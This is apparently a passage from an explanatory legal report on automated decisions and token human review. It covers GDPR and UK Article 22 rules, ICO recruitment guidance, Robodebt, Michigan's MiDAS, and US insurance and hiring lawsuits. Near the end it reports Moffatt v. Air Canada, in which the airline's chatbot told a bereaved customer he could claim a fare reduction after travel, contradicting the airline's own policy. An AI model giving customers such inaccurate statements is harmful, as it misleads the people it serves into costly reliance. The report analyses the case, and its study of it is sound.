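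Uber's fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. Companies often get such fines reduced or overturned after years of appeals. Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the EDPB reported that no court had made a final decision. So far the findings are only a regulator's, whereas the 2023 judgment on token review came from an appeal court. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the practices in question. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation.

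The same French complaint had already led to two Dutch fines against Uber, neither of which concerned human review. The first, €10 million in December 2023, was for failing to inform drivers, and the second, €290 million in July 2024, was for transferring data outside the EU.

### The British rules since February 2026

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with a similar Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, Articles 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

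Article 22A puts the idea behind the European guidelines into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules otherwise make automation easier. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", in words quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. An organisation no longer has to fit a significant automated decision into one of three exceptions, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the personal data.

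Stricter rules remain in Article 22B for decisions that use sensitive information, which the law calls special category data. The law firm Slaughter and May contrasts these more onerous rules with the relaxed position for other decisions. An organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or must meet stricter conditions involving a contract or a legal requirement or authorisation. Article 22D allows the government to make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

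Article 22C sets out the safeguards for every significant automated decision. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the regulator's draft guidance, groups them under four headings. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

A British organisation that overestimates how much its reviewers influence decisions can therefore break the law even where the law allowed it to automate them. Suppose the claims office believes its reviewers decide every refusal. It will see no need to tell customers that software made the decision or to offer the other safeguards. If the reviews turn out to be token, the office has failed to provide safeguards it could have offered quite easily.

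Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its March 2026 report on recruitment, a human reviewer counts only if they can really influence the decision before it is applied. They need the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Somebody who applies the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate doesn't count. Nor do the managers and psychologists who help configure a scoring tool, because they do their work before anybody applies and can't change a particular candidate's outcome.

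Time is not on that short list, although a reviewer with 2.1 minutes for each claim may have little chance to use that authority.

ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the draft guidance, warns that an organisation that misidentifies which step is the decision may also misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. In one of its examples, a hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency. If the hospital uses that ranking to triage them without meaningful human involvement, it has made an automated decision. Presumably, the doctor who eventually sees each patient doesn't change that.

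This guidance (ICO, 2026) is apparently still a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version since. Articles 22A to 22D are already in force, so organisations must apply the statutory test now, but the ICO may still change details of how it interprets the test. It also plans to draw on the guidance for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

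### Red, amber and green candidates

The ICO's recruitment report describes employers' use of tools that score applicants for suitability. Most of the employers it dealt with thought they were using decision support. They said hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select candidates for the next stage. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that, in practice, the employers were making solely automated decisions.

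Human review was weakest for candidates with low scores. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at these candidates' scores or answers. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when application numbers were high. The findings match what one would expect of managers with many applications and little time, but they are a regulator's conclusions from its contact with employers, and a court might judge an individual employer differently.

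In the ICO's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers, and the training made clear that all scores need review. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red candidates' rejections are solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button to reject each one.

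To see how an employer could miss this, suppose 400 people apply and the manager takes eight minutes to read an application properly.

| Score | Applicants | Read properly | Time spent | Tool's recommendation changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Green | 60 | 60 | 8 hours | 30 rejected |
| Amber | 100 | 50 | 6 hours 40 minutes | No clear recommendation |
| Red | 240 | 0 | 20 minutes | 0 |

The manager has worked for 15 hours and rejected half of the candidates the tool favoured. The override rate among the 300 applicants with a clear recommendation is 10 percent, which looks like independent judgment. But the manager never overrode the tool on a red candidate, and spent only five seconds on each one. An employer that checked only the overall rate could believe in good faith that people were making all of its decisions.

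These reviews are token because they were five-second glances, not because the override rate was zero. The ICO's case study doesn't classify the amber group, but by the same reasoning, the 50 in that group whose applications went unread also received automated decisions if the employer rejected them because of their scores.

A process can include real human judgement and still give almost none to the people it rejects, who most need protection. A candidate the tool rates green gets a careful reading and probably has little to complain about. A candidate wrongly rated red gets no reading, yet the rejection looks exactly like one that a person had considered. Something similar happened in the SCHUFA case, where the German court's finding concerned what banks did with insufficient scores.

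The ICO cites a survey in which 37 percent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc, which sells background checks, ran the survey. Many developers of scoring tools told customers to use the scores only to support human decisions, or at least didn't market them for making decisions. The ICO now expects developers to review how they design and advertise these tools.

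The ICO describes a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whether each person should progress. This is meaningful human involvement, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply. The employer in the invented example could meet this standard by having somebody read the other 290 applications properly, which would take nearly 39 more hours at the same pace. It could also advertise more narrowly to get fewer applications, or give the manager a quicker way to check the evidence behind a low score. If it does none of these, the ICO's alternative is to treat the rejections as automated and give the candidates the Article 22C safeguards.

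## Automated decisions by public agencies in court

A public agency can comply with data protection law and still lose in court, because its decisions must also meet the requirements of public law. A court reviewing a decision usually considers whether the agency had the power to make it and made it properly, not whether it was the best decision. A human reviewer can help with some of these requirements much more than with others.

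The most basic requirement is a legal basis. A court struck down Poland's profiling system because parliament had not specified which data it could use. In Britain, when a statute gives a power to a minister, officials in the department can normally use it on the minister's behalf. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025) warned government lawyers not to assume that this permission extends to software. Lord Sales is a justice of the UK Supreme Court, but his lecture doesn't bind any court.

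People also have a right to a fair hearing, which means knowing the case against them and having a chance to answer it. Indiana's denial notices, which used codes and stock phrases, failed on this ground.

When the law gives an official discretion, the official must actually use it. An official who applies a policy so rigidly that no exception is possible has "fettered" that discretion. Sales recalls a case in which the Home Secretary rubber-stamped other people's advice, and expects the same problem with officials who follow an algorithm unthinkingly. He suggests that using an algorithm could be lawful if the official can show that they exercised real oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. These conditions are close to the British test for meaningful human involvement.

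The official must also make adequate inquiries into the facts. Australia's Robodebt scheme had no legal basis because the government claimed debts without the facts needed to establish them.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's earnings from tax office records, spread them evenly over a period, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. A higher average suggested an overpayment. But the law based the benefit on what the person earned in each fortnight, as Murphy (2021) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* when he approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme.

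In a simplified example, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income the software assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None claimed | A$500 |
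| Benefit due on assumed income | None claimed | A$100 |

The software would calculate an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and claim back A$5,200. The student owes nothing.

The tax record and the arithmetic are both accurate. The only mistake is the assumption that the money arrived evenly, which a reviewer would not find by checking the sums but would see at once in a payslip or bank statement. Averaging gives the right answer for people on a steady wage, but many benefit recipients don't have one. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially unlikely to fit the assumption because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

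Before Robodebt, an officer would normally investigate a mismatch like this and could ask the employer for pay records before deciding whether the person owed anything. The scheme removed that check and left the recipient to explain the mismatch. The department automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they sent nothing, or too little to account for the difference, the software treated the average as correct and the earlier reports as wrong.

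This reversed the burden of proof, so people had to show that they had not been overpaid. Some of the periods in question were years in the past, and Murphy notes that people often had great difficulty getting payslips or statements from former employers. The software treated people who had lost their records the same as people who had no defence. The government then took money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors.

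### Warnings that changed nothing

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that the law would need to change. But by early March, the proposal prepared for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) reproduces these findings from the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023.

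By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsiders government decisions from outside the department, had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question. The tribunal members had the time and authority to review each case properly, and they did, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The software kept making the same error in other people's cases for another two and a half years.

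In November 2019, in the test case *Amato*, the government agreed to a court declaration that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and collected about A$751 million of it.

Murphy's 2021 declarations, also made with the government's consent, covered debts based solely on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. Murphy did not rule against using software to find mismatches. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received no money, largely because the government had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Some had sent that information only because of a Robodebt letter, but Murphy thought their claims would probably fail.

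An official's signature on every debt notice would therefore not have fixed the scheme. Having officials obtain the payslips would have prevented most of the problems, but that was the expensive part of the old process. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt.

### What the settlements cost

Under the first settlement, agreed in November 2020, the government paid A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. It also cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. Murphy called the scheme "a shameful chapter", but saw little evidence that senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

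The Royal Commission changed that calculation by publishing many thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class sought to appeal against the settlement so they could claim misfeasance in public office. They would have had to prove that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that the officials also knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

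The government settled again in September 2025, for up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for deciding how to divide the compensation. Beach approved the agreement in June 2026 and called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration". The misfeasance claims never went to trial, so no court has found any of the named officials liable. Around 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who repaid money can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or apply for more with evidence of their losses. The last individual claims may not be paid until July 2028.

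The New Daily puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of both settlements and the full value of the cancelled debts, although cancelling a debt that nobody lawfully owed is hardly a loss. The two settlements alone total A$660.5 million, and the government also had to refund the money and pay its own staff and lawyers to undo the scheme.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

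For almost two years after Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced its MiDAS software in 2013, the system issued many fraud findings without an employee reviewing them. The agency could then add penalties and interest and seize the accused person's wages or tax refund.

According to claimants who later sued, the agency's questionnaires did not explain why it suspected them. The agency sent the questionnaires only to people's online accounts, with no letter or email. Someone who had found a job and stopped claiming had little reason to log in. One claimant, Teddy Broe, learned that he supposedly owed more than $8,000 only after the deadline to appeal had passed, and the agency at first rejected his appeal as late.

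When the agency re-examined its fraud findings, it concluded that about 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 that MiDAS had made alone were wrong. Employees had played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44 percent of those were still wrong. Human involvement may well have helped, although the two groups could have contained different kinds of cases.

Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested through the agency's website. The agency took his tax refund the following June anyway. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later, the agency declared its findings against him "null and void", and it later returned his money.

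Bauserman could still sue after the agency returned his money, because his complaint was that it had taken the money without first giving him a fair chance to respond. The Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that people can claim damages from the state for such a violation of the state constitution, unless they have another adequate remedy. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third objected that the claimants had not asked the court to replace the test Michigan's lower courts had been using, and would have refused damages under that test. The court had to assume at that stage that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later in 2022, before a trial could decide that question.

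It had taken seven years just to establish that the claim could proceed. A third claimant, Karl Williams, dropped out because he had sued more than six months after losing his money. In England people normally have three months to seek judicial review, and Sales argues that judges should be more willing to extend the limit when an automated system is hard for outsiders to understand.

### A score nobody could check

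Bauserman could prove his innocence once somebody looked at his evidence, but teachers in Houston, Texas, had no comparable way to challenge scores that could lead to their dismissal. Between the 2011–12 and 2015–16 school years, the district gave considerable weight to "value-added" scores, which use test results to estimate how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' progress. An outside company, SAS Institute, calculated the scores with an algorithm it treated as a trade secret, and Education Week (2017) reported that the district could not see how it worked either. Soon after introducing the system, the district announced a goal of removing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News.

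In May 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process. Smith (2017), in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, described a conflict between a private company's understandable secrecy and public employees' constitutional protections. He pointed out that a score could be wrong for many reasons, including data-entry mistakes and computer glitches. Without access to the calculation, a teacher could not check for these errors.

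The district settled that October. It agreed to restrict its use of the scores and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union. Because the case never reached a final judgment, it does not establish that secret scores always deny due process. Still, it shows that even a hearing before a conscientious official may be worth little, because a Houston administrator who met with a teacher to reconsider a score would have had no more idea than the teacher whether it was correct.

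### Whether an automated letter is a decision

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, wanted to keep an automated result, unlike the people in the cases above, who were trying to escape one. In November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out. It offered to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

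Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington (2018), in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, all agreed that the letter, read naturally, said the payment would clear the whole debt. Moshinsky and Derrington nevertheless ruled for the tax office because, in their view, a decision to cancel interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Although the letter announced a decision, the officer had not reached any conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

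Kerr dissented, reasoning that the officer had the necessary authority and was doing his ordinary job, and that nothing in the letter could have warned Pintarich that it was wrong. He thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an agency could disown what looked like a decision because of what its officer had been thinking. He added that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare.

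Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it saw too little prospect of success. The lower court's ruling doesn't make every automated decision in Australia void. The majority accepted that their two-part description might not suit every legal issue, and some statutes expressly treat a computer's decision as the agency's own. Still, Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, took the case as a reason to ask whether traditional doctrines still suit the digital age.

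### What the official knew

English courts examine the quality of an official's reasoning more closely under the Tameside duty, which requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The duty comes from a 1976 dispute in which the education minister tried to stop a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, from keeping its selective schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister.

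An official who follows a software recommendation may have to show what they knew about it. Sales suggests the duty could require an agency to examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses to use. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that a council drawing data from many sources may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where important inputs came from or how good they are.

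The duty might also apply to things an agency has never tried to measure. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* surveys the case law on whether people can challenge public bodies for failing to collect information about how their policies work overall. An agency that knows how often its reviewers override the automated system, but has never checked a sample of the cases they approved, could be open to such a challenge.

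The duty of inquiry is modest in most cases. Courts generally let officials decide how far to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable decision-maker could have been satisfied with the information they had. The standard may be rising where someone's liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants.

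Asylum decisions could raise the same question. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) considers how public law applies to two Home Office tools, one of which summarises asylum interviews. If a summary left out a threat that the applicant had described, a caseworker who read only the summary would still make their own decision, but without knowing a relevant fact.

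### Where the doctrines conflict

That caseworker would probably pass the test in *Pintarich*, because a person reached a conclusion and acted on it, but could fail the Tameside test for not reading the interview. The two doctrines belong to different countries, so no court has had to reconcile them, but they give agencies opposite incentives. An agency defending a refusal wants to prove that the official considered the case properly, while an agency that regrets a generous letter, as the Australian tax office did, is better off proving that the official never considered it.

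*Pintarich* could also help someone who receives a harsh letter. If no one reached a conclusion, the recipient could argue that the agency never made a valid decision and that they owe nothing. But the agency might reply that without a decision there is nothing for a court to review. The Robodebt declarations avoided this problem because they treated the automated debts as decisions that were "not validly made", and did not address what any official had thought about them.

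Consistency causes a different problem. Sales counts it among the benefits of automation, since no caseworker can compare a new case with every earlier one, and English courts increasingly expect agencies to follow their own published policies. A manager who tells reviewers to depart from the software only in exceptional cases is therefore promoting equal treatment, but if the reviewers stop looking for exceptions, the agency has fettered its discretion. Robodebt applied its method consistently, and as a result treated people with very different working lives as if they had all earned a steady wage.

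British law on this may soon become clearer. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, has added automated decisions by public bodies to its programme, according to Local Government Lawyer. In the meantime, Sales proposes that when there are signs of a fault affecting many people, courts could require the agency to explain how its system works and what results it has produced, because the agency holds that information. Robodebt instead made benefit recipients do the explaining, though many no longer had their payslips.

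## Lawsuits against insurers, employers and other companies

Private companies generally don't owe the public-law duties that government agencies owe, so someone harmed by a company's automated decision needs another basis for a claim. Some newer statutes require a physician or manager to make the decision, but most prominent lawsuits rely at least partly on older law about broken promises, discrimination, consumer reports and misleading statements.

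Few of these cases have reached a final judgment. As in *Bauserman*, a US judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit at the start normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Plaintiffs who get past this stage can demand internal documents, including records of what the reviewers did, but they haven't yet proved their allegations.

### The promise that clinicians would decide

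Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the public insurance for older Americans, from UnitedHealthcare. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an account by a critic of the insurance industry.

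His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over a tool called nH Predict. It compares a patient with similar people in a database of about six million and estimates how much care the patient will need after a serious illness or injury. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate to decide when to stop paying for care, regardless of what the patient's doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who deviated from it. UnitedHealth denies this. Its subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

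In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare rules already govern how these insurers decide on coverage and override state law on the same subject. To rule on bad faith, for instance, he would have had to decide whether it was reasonable to use the nH Predict algorithm for denials, which is a matter for the federal rules. The lawsuit survived because UnitedHealth had told customers in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

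The claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith survived. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), these claims only require the court to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it had written. An insurer could avoid such a claim by deleting the sentence from its documents, without improving the review. The court hasn't decided how much a physician must do to "make" a decision, or whether approving the tool's estimate would be enough.

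Patients must normally complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Tunheim waived the requirement. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages so that nobody got a final ruling. If that is true, patients had a formal right to human review but could not complete the process.

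In September 2026 the case against UnitedHealth had not gone to trial, and no class had been certified. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that customers paid too much for insurance that did not include the promised decisions by clinicians. UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. A magistrate judge allowed the late change on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), but has not decided whether the defence is valid.

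### What a 90 percent reversal rate means

The complaint alleges that when patients appealed, UnitedHealth's claim denials were reversed more than 90 percent of the time and its refusals to authorise care in advance more than 80 percent of the time. According to Potter, it also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Social media posts have recast these allegations as a claim that the AI has a "90 percent error rate".

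If the company denies 100,000 claims and patients appeal 200 of the denials and win 180, they overturn 0.18 percent of all denials. Nobody has tested the other 99,800. More generally, let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If the appeals reach the right answer, the share of all denials that are wrong is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*. With the alleged figures (*a* = 0.002 and *r* = 0.9), this is 0.0018 + 0.998*u*, so it depends almost entirely on *u*, which cannot be determined from the appeals.

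Patients with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal, in which case *u* would be well below 90 percent. But someone recovering from a stroke may have a strong case and nobody to pursue it, so a low appeal rate is not evidence that the denials were right. Some reversals are also weak evidence that the original decision was wrong, because the patient supplied a missing record or the insurer preferred to pay rather than continue the dispute.

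The reversal rate doesn't isolate the effect of nH Predict either. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of those denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth's alleged rate for advance requests is therefore close to the industry-wide rate.

The plaintiffs cite the figure as evidence that UnitedHealth knew its tool was inaccurate. Even so, a company that loses nine out of ten appeals has good reason to examine its other denials. An estimate of how many of those were wrong would require an independent check of a random sample, as with the approvals in the claims office.

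### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in California, the plaintiffs say their health plans promised that a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary. They allege that Cigna used a system called PxDx to identify treatments that did not match preset criteria, and that its doctors then rejected the claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

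According to the insurance broker NFP, the complaint relies on reporting by the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna's doctors allegedly used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If a proper review takes six minutes, 100 hours is enough for only 1,000 of them, so most of the requests could not have been reviewed properly, however the doctors divided their time.

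Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because PxDx let its doctors review claims and approve or deny them. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in March 2025, even while assuming that the court should defer to Cigna's interpretation of its plans. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he found that Cigna read the promise to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the promise's plain language. He added that, as alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

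Drozd came closer than Tunheim to ruling that token review breaks a promise of human judgement, but he too assumed that the allegations were true. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company might also show that doctors had chosen the criteria carefully. If a test is never useful for a diagnosis, a doctor learns little from opening each file. But a patient may have an unusual reason for needing the test, and a medical director who never opens the file can't discover that reason.

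Cigna won much of the rest of the case at this stage. Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three plaintiffs' claims. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but offered no evidence of this.

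The other three plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans properly, and two of them can also pursue a claim under California law. The case was still pending in September 2026, when Potter noted that Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faced a similar class action.

### When the software company is the employer's agent

An insurer is usually held responsible for its own refusals, but an employer may screen applicants with software bought from another company. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection reportedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software's recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability.

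Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) points out that Workday was not going to employ Mobley. US employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers, so Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed because employers had allegedly handed over part of a traditional hiring task, rejecting some candidates and recommending others, to Workday's software. On this reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent just because a recruiter uses one to sort applicants. Lin rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find workers for employers.

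The age claim relies on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it to. The defendant can argue that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, but private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

Employers who read the recommended applications carefully may not correct such an effect. Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people over 40 apply, all equally qualified, and the software recommends 400 of the younger applicants and 200 of the older ones. A recruiter who reads only those 600 and, with perfect fairness, interviews one in ten will interview 40 younger applicants and 20 older ones. To correct the imbalance, the recruiter would have to read the applications the software did not recommend, which the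 ICO found British hiring managers were unlikely to do.

In May 2025 Lin conditionally certified a collective action for the age claim. A collective action under the age discrimination law covers only people who choose to join, whereas a typical class action for damages includes members unless they opt out. The proposed group was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been denied a recommendation, according to the Mealey's report *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

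Lin let the applicants proceed as a group, although Workday's customers may use its recommendations in different ways. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin considered disparate impact suitable for common evidence, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The applicants had allegedly all had to compete "on unequal footing". Workday objected that the group might number hundreds of millions, but Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Workday called the ruling preliminary and said it relied "on allegations, not evidence", according to People of Color in Tech (2026). The company can try to break up the group after both sides exchange evidence.

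Workday has since failed to end the case on legal grounds. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, but dismissed some state claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, HR Dive reported. The plaintiffs then amended their complaint. On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's civil rights law to continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). On 6 July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

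In January, Lin said the evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they could represent a class. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates or that Workday was the employers' agent. The agent theory also matters to employers, because a finding that the vendor acted for them would not free them from liability for their own hiring.

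### A match score as a consumer report

Applicants may be able to sue over a score without showing that it discriminates. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a proposed class action against Eightfold AI, whose software rates how well applicants fit a job. They argue that its "match score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for governing credit reports. Eightfold allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a person reviews their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

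The law covers some reports used for hiring as well as credit. If it applies, the employer must notify the applicant and get permission before obtaining the report. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy, and the applicant can dispute errors. FindLaw (2026) reports that Kistler and Bhaumik say they had no way to review or correct the data. These rights would let applicants spot false facts that a recruiter would have no reason to question, such as a job they never held. They would be less useful against a label like "introvert", because there is no obvious record to check it against.

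The plaintiffs argue that gathering outside data about applicants and ranking them for employers is enough to trigger the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). This argument would probably be harder to apply to software that scores only what the applicant sent to the employer. The lawsuit began in a California state court and had a federal case number by April 2026. The claims are still allegations, and the decisive question is whether a law written for reports about people also covers predictions about how they will fit a job.

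### An airline and its chatbot

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which has been decided, involved no human reviewer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for flights, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But its answer linked to a page on the same website where Air Canada stated that customers could not claim the reduction after travelling.

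Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within the 90 days, and kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

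The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on that statement. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

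The tribunal rejected the argument because Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The link to the correct rule did not help the airline, because it could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another or check them against each other. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

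In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax office was not bound by its own misleading letter because no official had made the decision it announced. Air Canada could not defend its chatbot's wrong answer in the same way, because a claim for negligent misrepresentation depends on what the company told the customer and how much care it took. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but a chatbot that gives thousands of customers the same wrong answer could expose a company to thousands of such claims.

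### Reviewers' records as evidence

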